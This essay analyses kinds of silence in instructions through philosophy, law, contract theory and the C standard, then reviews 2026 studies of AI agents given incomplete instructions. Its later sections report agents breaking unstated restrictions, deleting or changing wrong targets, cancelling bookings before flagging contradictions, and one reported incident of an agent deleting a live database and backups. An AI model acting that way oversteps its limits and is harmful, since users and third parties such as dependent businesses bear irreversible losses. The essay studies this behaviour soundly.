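Other silences look just like these on the page. The director didn't need to tell the assistant to write in English, because all her clients speak it and the firm writes to them only in English. This is an *understood default*, the counterpart of an implicit truth in a story. For example, Conan Doyle didn't need to mention that Holmes has a liver.

She also forgot that the telephone number will change. This is an *oversight*, and it differs from the rest because she has no intention about the number. If the assistant asked about it, she would thank him and look it up.

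Finally, she asks him to send copies to the accounts and sales departments. She doesn't mention the legal department, so he can infer that she doesn't want it to get a copy. This is an *exclusion*. Lawyers have a maxim for the inference, *expressio unius est exclusio alterius* ("mentioning one thing excludes another"). The inference works only if the list seems complete. If she had said "tell people who need to know, such as accounts", he could infer nothing about the legal department.

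The assistant has to sort these silences using what he knows about her and about letters, because her words don't distinguish them. A letter about a move normally gives a date, so he has reason to notice that the date is missing, much as readers of *Metamorphosis* notice that Gregor Samsa isn't surprised. But he can't tell from the omission alone why she left the date out. If the landlord had signed the lease that morning and she had forgotten to mention the date, the same instruction would contain an oversight.

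### Weak and strong permission

Suppose the assistant defends his "1 March" by pointing out that the director never told him not to give a date. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright drew a distinction that shows why this defence is weak. Von Wright (1963), in *The Analysis of Norms*, called an act *weakly permitted* if the authority, here the director, has not forbidden it. An act is *strongly permitted* if she has not forbidden it and it is also "subject to norm", which roughly means she has considered it and decided to allow it.

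Von Wright had earlier treated permission as nothing more than the absence of a prohibition. He changed his mind partly because nobody can list every possible act. People keep inventing new ones, and a lawgiver can't have decided to allow something that never occurred to her. (He claims that nobody could get drunk before the discovery of distilling, which overlooks wine.)

Later writers often take strong permission to mean explicit permission, as *Obligation, Free Choice, and the Logic of Weakest Permissions* does in passing. For von Wright, a strong permission can also follow logically from other norms, even if the authority doesn't realize it has given it. If the director tells the assistant that he may arrange the letter however he likes, he has strong permission to start with the address, although she never mentioned addresses.

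The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross, in *Directives and Norms* (1968), disputed von Wright's claim that one cannot define permission as the negation of an obligation. But the two kinds of permission differ at least in practice. Von Wright suggests that someone who gives permission may be promising not to interfere. The director goes back on what she said if she rearranges the assistant's paragraphs after telling him to choose the order himself, but not if she merely failed to mention the order.

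If only her words count, all three of the original silences give the assistant weak permission. She hasn't forbidden him to name a date, but she hasn't forbidden him to write the letter in verse either, so he can learn almost nothing about what she wants from what she didn't forbid. Strong permission is more useful, but it doesn't show whether she wants him to use his judgment or the choice doesn't matter to her. She could tell him to choose both the order and the typeface, and he would have to know her purposes to see which choice deserved some thought.

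An authority can deal with all silences at once by adding a general rule. Von Wright calls a set of norms *closed* if it contains a rule permitting whatever the other norms don't forbid. The opposite rule, forbidding whatever they don't permit, leads to a contradiction. The director hasn't permitted the assistant either to use Garamond or to refrain from using it, so the rule would forbid both. Von Wright notes that a weaker version could forbid only positive acts that nobody has permitted. But then the assistant couldn't use any typeface the director hadn't approved, so he couldn't finish the letter.

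### Gaps in a set of rules

The Argentine legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin defined gaps in a set of rules more exactly in *Normative Systems* (1971). They start with an action and list the possible cases by combining the facts that matter. The rules have a gap if, in at least one case, they don't determine whether the action is obligatory, forbidden or optional. Their main example, from Argentine law, concerns an owner who wants to recover land from somebody who got it from a person who didn't own it.

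Suppose the office director has two standing rules for her assistant. He must show her every letter to a client before he sends it. If a letter goes to a member of staff and doesn't mention money, he may choose whether to show it to her. There are four cases, because a letter can go to a client or to a member of staff, and it may or may not mention money.

| Who gets the letter | Does it mention money? | Must he show it to her first? |
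|---|---|---|
| A client | Yes | Yes |
| A client | No | Yes |
| A member of staff | Yes | The rules give no answer |
| A member of staff | No | He may choose |

The director's rules have a gap when a letter to a member of staff mentions money. The case below it is different, because the rules leave the choice to him and so settle what he may do. Similarly, the order of the paragraphs is a gap in the broad sense, because the instruction doesn't specify one. But if the director has told him to choose, her rules have no gap in Alchourrón and Bulygin's sense.

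The principle that whatever isn't forbidden is permitted doesn't fill the gap by itself. Alchourrón and Bulygin argued that "permitted" can mean two things here. If it means weakly permitted, the principle only repeats that the rules contain no prohibition, which the assistant already knew. If it means strongly permitted, the principle means that rules without a prohibition always contain a permission, and the table shows that this is false. The director could close the gap by adopting the principle as a third rule, but it doesn't apply unless she does.

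Barca (2020), in *Mind the (legal) gap*, credits them with showing that this principle can't prove that every legal system is complete. He also reports that Ruiz Manero and Bayón later defended a reinterpreted version of it as a true and widely shared belief. Even if they are right about law, such a belief is a default that people happen to accept, and the people in an office may not share one.

The table can also miss an oversight. A letter dismissing an employee needn't mention money, so the rules allow the assistant to send it without showing it to the director. She would be horrified, because she never thought of dismissals when she made the rules. Alchourrón and Bulygin called this an *axiological gap*, where the rules give a bad answer because whoever made them overlooked a fact that should have mattered. An assistant who follows such a rule may do something the director would never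 have wanted, even though he isn't filling a gap.

### Congress and the herring boats

American judges have argued for decades about what it means when Congress leaves something out of a statute. In 1977 Congress required factories in places with dirty air to get permits for "new or modified major stationary sources" of pollution. It didn't specify whether a source was a whole factory or a single piece of equipment. The Environmental Protection Agency decided in 1981 that states could treat a whole factory as one source. A factory could then replace a furnace without a permit, as long as its total pollution didn't rise.

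In *Chevron U. S. A. Inc. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an agency's decision and set a test for later cases. If Congress had answered the exact question, judges had to follow its answer. If the statute was "silent or ambiguous" on the point, they had to accept any reasonable answer from the agency that administered it.

The Court offered three guesses about why Congress hadn't answered. Perhaps Congress wanted the agency to strike the balance between clean air and economic growth. Perhaps it never considered the question in such detail. Or perhaps neither side could win a majority, and both decided to take their chances with the agency. The Court said that, for judges, "it matters not which of these things occurred."

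The first guess describes discretion and the second an oversight. The third is close to deliberate openness, since both sides knew they were leaving the question unanswered, though each presumably hoped for its own answer. Diplomats also leave questions open this way, as in UN Resolution 242. The *Chevron* rule treated all three as discretion, so judges no longer had to find out why Congress had left something out.

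Forty years later, a dispute about herring boats ended that rule. The government may require fishing boats to carry observers who collect data on the catch. Congress named three groups that must pay for the observers: foreign boats, boats in certain quota programs, and boats in the North Pacific. It didn't mention boats that fish for Atlantic herring. In 2020 the fisheries agency required some of those boats to pay for an observer, at up to $710 a day, when the government didn't provide one.

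The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), described how lower-court judges who all had the full text of the statute read this omission in three ways. The majority of an appeals court in Washington found the law unclear and, following *Chevron*, let the agency decide. Judge Justin Walker dissented, reading the omission as an exclusion because Congress had expressly made other boats pay. The appeals court in Boston relied on what it called a "default norm" that businesses bear the cost of obeying regulations.

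The Supreme Court didn't choose between these readings of the fishing law. It had agreed to decide only whether to overrule or clarify *Chevron*. The American Constitution Society's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and Relentless, Inc. v. Department of Commerce* points out that the Court could have taken the narrower option of clarifying the rule for statutory silence about controversial powers. Instead, it overruled *Chevron*. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the majority that a presumption about what Congress meant is legitimate only if it comes close to reality. He thought *Chevron*'s presumption did not, since many or perhaps most statutory ambiguities may be unintentional. Congress can still give an agency discretion, for example by telling it to do what is "appropriate" or "reasonable", but judges must find that it has done so.

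Roberts also maintained that every statute has a single best meaning, however impenetrable its wording. Justice Kagan, dissenting, thought that Congress's instructions can leave gaps. This resembles the dispute between Blumberg and Holguín, who believe there is one true answer to how many hairs Holmes has on his head, and Lewis, who doesn't. But a court can't leave its question open as philosophers can, because it has to decide whether the boat's owner must pay.

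Roberts seems right that an oversight by Congress isn't a decision to let an agency choose, but it isn't a decision to let judges choose either. If Congress never thought about a question, its silence can't settle who should answer it, so some other rule has to. The majority found that rule in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires reviewing courts to decide "all relevant questions of law".

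In that Act, Congress told courts to defer to agencies on matters of fact and policy, but included no such provision for questions of law. The majority called the omission "telling" and read it as an exclusion. Kagan pointed out that Congress hadn't expressly told courts to decide questions of law afresh, either. The majority answered that some things "go without saying", treating this second omission as an understood default. Both readings may be correct, since courts had decided such questions for themselves long before 1946. But the majority needed that history, because it couldn't have justified either reading from the silence alone.

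Despite the fishermen's victory, a district court in Rhode Island upheld the rule again when their case returned there. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Relentless Inc. v. U.S. Department of Commerce*, the court found that Congress had explicitly given the agency discretion to make rules it deems "necessary and appropriate". Bloomberg Law's *Fishermen's Case That Overturned Chevron Sees Agency Rule Upheld* reports that the judge also relied on the default norm, while conceding that Congress hadn't explicitly authorized charging fishermen for observers. In the New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Asks First Circuit to Reel in Rule Requiring Fishermen to Pay* (2026), the fishermen's lawyers deny that such a norm exists. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Relentless Inc. v. Department of Commerce* (2026) lists their appeal as pending in January 2026.

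### Terms that nobody would want

Contracts can also be silent on a point, and a judge will then usually try to supply the term that the parties would have agreed on if they had thought about it. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989) that a court should sometimes supply a term that at least one party would not have wanted. They called this a *penalty default*, and it is meant to make people speak up before they sign.

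One of their examples comes from the American law of sales. If the parties to a sale leave out the price, a court can supply a reasonable one, but if they leave out the quantity, the court won't enforce the contract, as if they had agreed on a quantity of zero. The parties wouldn't have wanted that. But a judge can look up a market price, whereas he would struggle to work out how many bolts a buyer had needed, and the parties could easily have written the number down.

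Their best-known example is *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an 1854 English case. A mill in Gloucester stood idle with a broken crankshaft, and a carrier was late delivering the shaft to the engineers who were to make a new one. The miller sued for the profits he had lost. The court held that a carrier who doesn't know of a customer's special circumstances is liable only for the losses that usually follow from a delay.

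Some invented figures show why this rule might be a good one. Out of 100 customers, 90 would lose £10 from a late delivery and 10 would lose £1,000, but the carrier can't tell which are which. One delivery in twenty is late. If the carrier has to pay for every loss, he pays £5.45 per customer on average and adds that to everyone's bill. A customer with £1,000 at stake gets protection worth £50 for £5.45, so he has good reason to keep quiet about how much he could lose.

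But his silence can prevent precautions that are worth the money. Suppose that for £15 the carrier could take special care of a parcel and cut the chance of delay to one in a hundred. This would save £40 for a customer with £1,000 at stake, but an average of only £4.36 each across all his customers, so a carrier who can't tell them apart won't do it for anyone.

Now suppose the carrier owes at most £10 unless the customer has warned him of a larger loss. A customer with £1,000 at stake who keeps quiet can expect to lose about £50. If he warns the carrier, the carrier can take special care and insure him fully for £25. He will therefore speak up, and the other 90 customers will no longer pay for his risk.

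Whether this rule is a *penalty* default is debatable, but the reasoning holds either way. In the example, 90 of the 100 customers would have chosen the limit anyway, so a judge who gave most people what they wanted would reach the same rule. Eric Posner argued in 2006 that contract law contains no penalty defaults at all.

The example also shows that a rule for filling silences can change what they mean. When the carrier had to pay for every loss, he learned nothing when a customer mentioned no special loss, because there was still a 10% chance that the customer had £1,000 at stake. When his liability is limited and everyone knows it, customers with that much at stake have a reason to say so, and the carrier can infer from a customer's silence that the loss would be small.

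### What a C compiler may do

Programmers have gone further than lawyers in labelling omissions. The C standard, which defines the programming language C, is partly a set of instructions to people who write compilers, the programs that turn C into code a machine can run. The committee that maintains the standard uses different names for different ways of leaving a compiler's behaviour open.

Behaviour is *unspecified* if the committee allows two or more possibilities and doesn't care which one the compiler picks each time, as with the typeface in the director's letter. For example, a program may call one function that asks for the user's name and another that asks for his age, and pass both answers to a third. The compiler can put the two questions in either order, and it needn't be consistent.

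Behaviour is *implementation-defined* if the people who write the compiler must also document their choice. One example is whether the basic type for storing a character can hold negative numbers. This is closer to discretion with a duty to report. The director could do the same by telling the assistant to choose the order and add a note explaining it.

Behaviour is *undefined* if the committee imposes no requirements on it. This happens, for example, when a program adds 1 to the largest number that an ordinary signed integer can hold. On many machines the result would wrap round to a large negative number, so a programmer may try to catch the overflow by testing whether *x* + 1 is less than *x*. But because the overflow is undefined, the compiler can assume that it never happens. The test would then always be false, so the compiler may delete it.

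Under the standard, "the omission of any explicit definition of behavior" also makes behaviour undefined, just as the word "undefined" does. This is a closing rule of the kind von Wright described, so an oversight by the committee has the same effect as a deliberate decision. The rule gives compiler writers very broad permission, and it means programmers can't rely on anything the committee left out.

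A director who labelled her omissions like this would save her assistant a lot of guessing, but she would have to think of each one first. The committee's blanket rule removes the need to anticipate each omission by putting the risk of all of them on the programmer. The same rule would work poorly in an office, because it would excuse the assistant for writing "1 March".

### Where the comparison with fiction fails

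These silences partly resemble the gaps in stories. The typeface is like the colour of Moriarty's eyes, which a reader may imagine freely, and the date is like the question of whether Deckard is a replicant. But Ridley Scott's opinion didn't settle that question for viewers of *Blade Runner*, whereas the director's answer about the date does settle what the assistant should write. An instruction exists to get her what she wants, so she has an authority over it that a storyteller may lack over a finished story. She can also make a new decision, so if the landlord signs the lease tomorrow and she chooses 1 April, the assistant can write a date that would have been made up today.

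Readers of an instruction can't always ask its author what an omission meant. In *Loper Bright* the Supreme Court noted that Congress can revise a statute if it dislikes a court's reading, but the current Congress can't report what the Congress that passed the statute in 1976 had in mind. The parties to a contract are usually still alive when they reach court, but by then each has a reason to remember the bargain in his own favour. The author of a will is dead by the time anyone carries it out, so judges can't ask him what he meant, much as readers of *Macbeth* can't ask Shakespeare.

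The person who carries out an instruction can also make some answers true by choosing them. If the assistant chooses Garamond, the letter is in Garamond, but a reader who imagines Moriarty with blue eyes doesn't change Conan Doyle's stories. The date of the firm's move is more like Moriarty's eyes, because typing "1 March" doesn't make the firm move on that day. The assistant can properly fill a silence only where he has the authority to decide the answer, which he has for the letter but not for the move.

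Someone following an instruction can judge his choices by its purpose, which readers of fiction often can't do. Clients have to be able to find the new office, so a sequence that hides the address is a bad one, even if the director never thought about sequence. A reader has no comparable reason to imagine a character's eyes as blue rather than brown.

Mistakes about omissions can also do more harm in instructions than in stories. A reader who decides that the governess in *The Turn of the Screw* is mad may miss half the story, but that harms nobody else. A client who relies on the 1 March date may turn up at an empty building, and a fisherman may pay $710 a day because of how a judge reads an omission. But leaving a gap in an instruction can do as much harm as filling it. If the assistant omits the new telephone number because nobody gave it to him, clients will keep ringing the old one after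 the firm has moved.

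## When to leave an instruction open

When an instruction leaves something out, the person carrying it out can fill the gap quietly, fill it and say so, ask, or leave the matter open in the result. The letter about the move to Bridge Street calls for all four. The assistant can choose the typeface without telling anyone. If he puts the new address above the greeting, he should probably mention it when he hands over the draft, so that the director can object. He has to ask for the new telephone number. Nobody has set the date of the move, so the letter should neither give nor imply one.

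The letter can leave the date open and still be complete. The clients learn where the office is moving and that the firm will write again about the timing, so they know as much about the date as the director does.

Filling a gap and saying so works only if someone learns of the assumption in time to correct it. If the assistant types "1 March" and tells the director that he assumed it, she can cross it out. But if he posts the letter himself and leaves a note on her desk, the clients get the date without knowing that he assumed it. Even if he wrote "probably 1 March" in the letter, they would wrongly conclude that the firm had a date in mind.

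### Guessing or asking

The choice between guessing and asking is the easiest to calculate. Whitten, Chen and Baddam (2026), in *2.5-D Decomposition for LLM-Based Spatial Construction*, calculated it for a program that builds with coloured blocks from written instructions, many of which omit a colour or the number of blocks. A correct build earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 10. The program may ask one question per round, but asking loses 5 points.

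If the program guesses and has a probability *p* of being right, it can expect to score

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10.

If the program asks and gets the right answer, it scores 10 − 5 = 5. Guessing has the same expected score when *p*, the chance of guessing right, is 0.75, so the program should ask whenever *p* is lower.

For a missing number, the program can copy the height of a neighbouring stack or assume three blocks. Such guesses are right about 65% of the time, which makes them worth 3 points on average. Asking is worth 5, so the program asks. When Whitten and colleagues stopped it from asking questions, the share of correct builds fell from 94.6% to 76.7%.

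The calculation assumes the answer is correct. In this game another language model answers the questions, and it is given only the coordinates of the finished structure. If the program asks how many blocks should be in "the stack", the other model has no way to identify which stack is meant and answers wrongly 23% of the time. Asking is then worth only 20 × 0.77 − 15 = 0.4 points, so the program would do better to guess. Whitten and colleagues avoided this problem by having the program name the colour of the blocks in its question.

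The threshold of 0.75 also depends on the scores. Asking is better when the penalty for a question is less than (1 − *p*) times the difference between the scores for a right result and a wrong one. That difference is 20 points here. If a wrong build also knocked down a tower worth 180 points, the difference would be 200, and the program should ask unless it was at least 97.5% sure. If the difference were still 20 but the penalty for a question were 15 points because the person who could answer was hard to reach, the program should ask only when its guess had less than a 25% chance of being right.

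### When nobody has decided

The formula can therefore allow for irreversible mistakes and for authors who are hard to reach. But it works only when there is a right answer, because *p* is the chance of giving that answer. Every instruction in the block game has a target structure, but the letter has no right date yet because the director hasn't chosen one. The assistant might estimate a 90% chance that the firm will move on 1 March, but that isn't his chance of being right if he writes that date. A letter announcing it is wrong when he posts it, even if the director picks the same date a month later.

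Leaving the matter open needs a value of its own. Suppose the assistant doesn't know why the date is missing and thinks there is a probability *q* that the director has settled on one. The scores below are invented. If she has settled on a date, the right one scores 10, a wrong one loses 10, and a letter without a date loses 2, because she has to add it to the draft. If she hasn't, any date loses 10 and a letter without one scores 10. A question costs 5 and always leads to the right letter. If *p* is now his chance of guessing her date when she has one, the three choices are worth:

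- guessing: 20*pq* − 10
- asking: 5
- leaving the date open: 10 − 12*q*

An assistant who is good at guessing her dates might put *p* at 0.9. Under the formula for the block game, his guess would be worth 8 points, more than asking. But if the chance *q* that she has chosen a date is only 30%, guessing loses 4.6 points on average, asking gains 5, and leaving the date open gains 6.4. With these scores, he should leave the date open without asking whenever *q* is below about 0.42.

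The value of leaving something open depends on the circumstances. A missing date does little harm in a draft, since the director can add it, but more in a letter already sent to the clients. If leaving out a date that she had chosen lost 10 points instead of 2, the same assistant should leave the date open only if *q* was below 0.25. He should ask if *q* was between 0.25 and about 0.83, and guess if it was higher. If the loss stayed at 2 points but she was on a long flight, and waiting for her answer lost 12, leaving the date open would be better than asking at any *q* below 1. Guessing would still be his best choice if he was more than two-thirds sure that she had a date.

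The loss in the score should also include the wasted morning of any client who relies on a made-up date, since the client had no part in the instruction and no chance to clarify it. If the assistant counts only his own embarrassment, making up a date may seem worth the risk.

### Agents that carry on

Several studies in 2026 tested what AI *agents* do when an instruction leaves something out. An agent is a language model that acts through software tools, for instance by editing files or running commands. A *harness* is the program that connects the model to its tools.

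Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, adapted 48 practical tasks, such as setting permissions on a directory or summarizing an access log. They wrote a full version of each and six versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. They ran five models in four harnesses, three times on each version, for a total of 20,160 runs. They scored whether the agent finished the task separately from whether it kept to the restrictions in the full version. Some of the results were:

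| What the agent was given | Finished the task | Kept to the restrictions | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instruction | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When constraints were ambiguous or missing, compliance fell by an average of 73 points and task completion by only 2. With no constraints at all, compliance fell by 94 points, and the agents finished slightly more tasks than with full instructions.

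The 4.7% is hard to interpret because Huang and colleagues scored agents against restrictions that nobody had told them about. In a scheduling task, for example, they deleted the request's ban on using certain material but kept the ban in the scoring. In von Wright's terms, using the material was then weakly permitted. Some of the deleted rules, such as not opening other people's credentials, may have been defaults that a careful employee would follow without being told. It would help to know how many people would have followed the unstated rules. The ambiguous versions are a fairer test because they gave the agents some warning, and the agents still broke the restrictions more than half the time.

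The agents got no reply if they asked for clarification, so Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of a reply by replacing the result of each run in which an agent asked with the average result for the full instruction. When the goal was missing, the share of runs that both finished the task and kept to the restrictions rose from 12.5% to 36.6%. When restrictions were missing, the share rose only from zero to 3.2%, because agents seldom asked. Unlike a missing goal, a missing restriction doesn't prevent an agent from continuing.

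### The wrong branch

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested similar behaviour in DevOps, the work of building software and keeping it running. They based 69 tasks on documented accidents and known behaviour of the tools, and wrote 32 versions of each instruction. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified its target, and whether a mistake would spread to a shared system. For example, one version might tell the agent to delete a branch of a code repository by its full name, and another to delete "the old one" when several branches fit. Five combinations of model and harness worked without asking for confirmation before each action.

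The agents touched the wrong object or did more than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs where they acted. They often didn't act, so the share of all runs was 27.0% to 46.3%, although the abstract gives the higher range for all runs.

Most of the damage came from unclear targets. When the instruction fully specified the target, 67.9% of the agents' actions were both correct and no broader than necessary. With the vaguest descriptions, that share fell to 8.6%, and 75.1% of actions hit a wrong target. The agents usually picked a plausible candidate from what they could see instead of asking which one the user meant.

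Higher stakes made almost no difference to how often agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it could spread to others and nobody could undo it. By the calculation above, a larger loss should make an agent much less willing to guess. Ji and colleagues cite the PocketOS incident of 2026, in which an agent reportedly working on a test system deleted the company's live database and its backups. This also harmed the car-rental businesses that relied on the database, which had given the agent no instructions.

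Whether an agent asked depended partly on its harness. The same OpenAI model asked the user a question in 31.8% of runs in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, but in 10.5% of runs in OpenCode, another harness. Ji and colleagues suspect Codex makes asking easier by offering it as a tool. If so, a low rate of questions doesn't necessarily mean a model failed to notice the gap.

### Asking, assuming and unaware

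An agent has more room to leave a matter open in a research report, since it can write that the answer depends on something the user didn't specify. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied agents that search the web in many steps and write long answers with citations. They took research questions from three benchmarks and removed the scope, replaced technical terms with vague ones, removed the user's stated preferences, or did all three. They labeled a response *ask* if the agent asked for clarification, *assume* if it made an assumption and said so, and *unaware* if it answered without any sign of noticing the gap.

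Across combinations of agent, benchmark and missing information, 47% to 97% of responses showed no awareness that anything was missing or vague. Agents asked for clarification in at most 18.1% of responses, and never asked in just over half of the combinations. On one benchmark, when all three kinds of information were missing or vague, an agent called DR Tulu asked in 0.2% of cases, stated an assumption in 12.6%, and showed no awareness in 87.2%. Its average score on the criteria for the original question fell from 0.791 to 0.294. But the agents' citations supported their claims about as often as when nothing was missing, so a user could check every reference in such a report and find nothing wrong, even though the report answered a different question from the one he had in mind.

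Stating an assumption didn't prevent the loss. In three of the four conditions, quality fell further when agents stated an assumption than when they were unaware of the gap. This doesn't show that stating an assumption makes an answer worse. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice the worst gaps and overlook those that are easy to guess, which would mean the questions where they stated an assumption were harder to begin with.

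"Unaware" may also be an unfair label in some cases. One full question was about using an inhaled drug to stop bleeding after tonsil surgery. With the surgery removed, the question was about bleeding in general, and DR Tulu wrote mostly about coughing up blood. The answer's score fell from 0.83 to 0.42 because the judge still graded it as an answer about tonsil surgery. Someone who really had asked about bleeding in general might have been satisfied with it, and an agent that gave it without comment wouldn't have missed anything.

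### Whether agents know when to stop

An agent that always asks for clarification would do well on incomplete instructions but be useless on complete ones. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should act on one task. The other differs in one way, such as a missing detail, a contradiction or a broken tool, and the agent should refuse it or ask for clarification. An agent passes only if it gets both right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

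The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. On average, the models acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks where they should act, but held back correctly in only 59.1% of the tasks where they should not. Models that were better at acting weren't better at judging when to hold back. Within a pair, a model that succeeded at the first task was, if anything, slightly less likely to succeed at the second.

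When a user asked for a cancellation and a new booking but gave contradictory instructions for the booking, seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. Asking the user about it then could not restore the cancelled seat. An agent that means to leave something open has to notice the gap before it takes an action it can't undo.

Under this scoring, refusing and asking both count as success. But on a task that changes something, an agent would normally fail if it carried out the main action and left the uncertain detail blank, as the assistant does with the missing date. That may be right for a flight, which an airline can't book without a destination, but it would be wrong for the letter, which the assistant can finish without a date.

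### Silence that somebody meant

None of these studies includes an omission like the missing date, where the user left something open on purpose and the right result keeps it open. In the block game and the DevOps tasks, the designers fixed the correct outcome in advance. Huang and colleagues removed or blurred information in complete instructions, and Wen and colleagues did the same with complete questions. In Liu and colleagues' tasks, something has gone wrong, so an agent that leaves a detail open is reacting to a fault rather than respecting a user's choice.

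The closest attempt is *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which tried to exclude such cases. The researchers made 285 incomplete versions of long workplace, tool-use and programming tasks by deleting one or two pieces of information from each. They recognized that a deletion sometimes leaves a clear but different instruction. Cutting "between the age of 18-34" from a request to find all users in that age group leaves a request to find all users. An agent that finds all users has obeyed the new instruction, although it would fail a test designed for the old one. The researchers ran agents on each shortened task and used a language model to help identify those that had become valid new tasks. They found 18 among the 233 candidates from one benchmark and removed them.

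That was sensible for measuring how agents deal with missing information, but it removed the cases where an omission can mean something, such as that the user doesn't want an age limit. The remaining tasks all have a hidden answer. Pu and colleagues also used another language model to simulate the user. It supplied the deleted information on request and otherwise told the agent to use its best judgement, so it never replied that the user hadn't decided.

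Some users in Wen and colleagues' study may have been undecided about what they wanted to ask, though not in its test questions. To learn what people leave out, Wen and colleagues collected conversations from three junior researchers who had revised their questions after reading an unsatisfactory answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question contained information that the first one lacked. Wen and colleagues treat this as an omission, but some of the junior researchers may have decided on a narrower question only after reading the answer. A broad answer would then have been a reasonable response to the first question, and may have helped them decide.

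A better test could borrow Liu and colleagues' pairs. Both tasks would ask for a letter about an office move and give no date. The firm's files would contain a signed lease with the date in one task, and an email from the landlord saying he hadn't signed yet in the other. The agent would pass if it used the date in the first letter and neither gave nor implied one in the second. If agents learn only from tasks where the missing detail can always be found, they may come to treat every omission as a mistake by the user.

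### What the developers ask for

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models behave. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) warns that an assistant may misunderstand a task, so that a user who says "clean up my desktop" might lose all his files. To prevent this, the assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". An earlier edition had a similar guideline, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* as "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate."

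Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and the company uses it to train them. An unofficial *Glossary* of its terms includes *background desiderata*, the standards a response should meet even if the user never mentions them. These correspond to understood defaults, such as writing the letter in English.

Together, these passages cover filling a gap quietly, filling it and saying so, and asking. The letter shows why a model may also need to leave a gap open. Implicit standards can't supply the date because there isn't one, and stating an assumption to the director doesn't protect the clients if the letter has already gone out. Asking would work, but only because the director would tell the assistant to leave the date out.

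"As appropriate" also leaves the model with the hard decision of when to ask, much as Congress leaves decisions to an agency when it writes "appropriate" in a statute. A developer could hardly list every case, but it could explain what makes a question worth asking. The tests suggest that agents need the most help with mistakes that nobody can undo, since the DevOps agents were almost as willing to act when such a mistake was possible as when it wasn't.

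### The case against leaving things open

One complaint is that leaving a matter open can be an evasion. If a firm never says when it will move, its clients can't complain that it moved late. An assistant who is afraid of being wrong could also leave out the address and telephone number and call the result faithful to his instructions.

Asking also has drawbacks. Pu and colleagues list three: a question interrupts someone, it holds up the work until he answers, and too many questions make him trust the agent less. On one of their sets of 100 incomplete tasks, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each succeeded on 32 more tasks when they could question a simulated user. Sonnet asked questions in 73% of its runs, with about 1.1 in each, and GPT-5.2 asked in 97%, with about 1.7 in each. A language model reviewed the runs with questions and judged that GPT-5.2 had asked unnecessary ones in 38% of them.

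Pu and colleagues also varied what they told Sonnet about the user. When they said he was waiting to answer its questions, Sonnet asked 266 over 300 runs, and its average score for partial progress rose by 25.6 points. When they said he was a busy executive, it asked 124, and the score rose by 16.7. The extra 142 questions added another 8.9 points, so they helped, but less on average than the questions Sonnet still asked when told the user was busy.

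However, frequent questions sometimes helped. On a set of programming tasks, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of runs and raised its success rate from 69% to 91%. Sonnet asked in 11% of runs and did not improve, though its success rate had started at 79%. An agent that has learned not to bother people may also fail to ask about an important detail.

Most of these drawbacks come from asking. Leaving a matter open in the result interrupts nobody and needn't delay the work. The assistant can finish the letter while the director is on a plane. If she will read the draft before he posts it, he can explain in a note at the top that he left out the date because he couldn't find one. The note serves as a question that she can answer when it suits her, or ignore if she wanted the date left out.

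An assistant who leaves out what he could have found or decided himself can fairly be accused of evasion. He can answer the charge by being specific about what is missing. If he writes "We will write to you with the date once we have signed the lease", the clients know what is undecided and when to expect an answer, whereas "details to follow" could hide something he should have found out or decided. He also has to do the rest of the job properly. A letter that gives the address, a map and the reason for the move, and leaves out only the date, doesn't look like an attempt to avoid a decision.

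Sometimes the result can't be left open. The block-building program has to choose a number of blocks, because any stack it builds will have a particular height. The assistant also can't leave the telephone number open once the firm has moved. If he can't reach the director, he can print the old number and say that it will change.

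## Measuring whether models say that the text does not say

An agent that leaves something open still has a job to finish, but a model answering questions about a text can reply that the text doesn't say. This reply is one kind of *abstention*, or declining to give a definite answer. Researchers have tested whether models abstain when they should since at least 2018, but their tests usually count several kinds of reply as abstention, and a model can give most of them without having noticed a gap.

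### Four reasons for not answering

Suppose a student asks a model four questions about *Macbeth*, and the model has to answer from memory.

1. How many children did Lady Macbeth have? The text is silent, so the model should reply that the play doesn't say.
2. What is the tenth word of the third act? The play has an answer, but a model that can't recall it should say that it doesn't know.
3. Why does Lady Macbeth poison her husband? She doesn't, so the model should reject the premise.
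4. Who is "he" when Macduff says "He has no children"? The scene supports both Malcolm and Macbeth, so the model should give both.

If the model replied "I don't know" to all four questions, it would avoid inventing anything, but the reply fits only the second. For the first, it suggests that the number is somewhere in the play, and the student may go looking for it. For the third, it leaves him believing in the poisoning. "The play doesn't say" would be plainly wrong about the tenth word. It is right only for the first question, where it tells the student that Shakespeare left the matter open.

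### From SQuAD 2.0 to AbstentionBench

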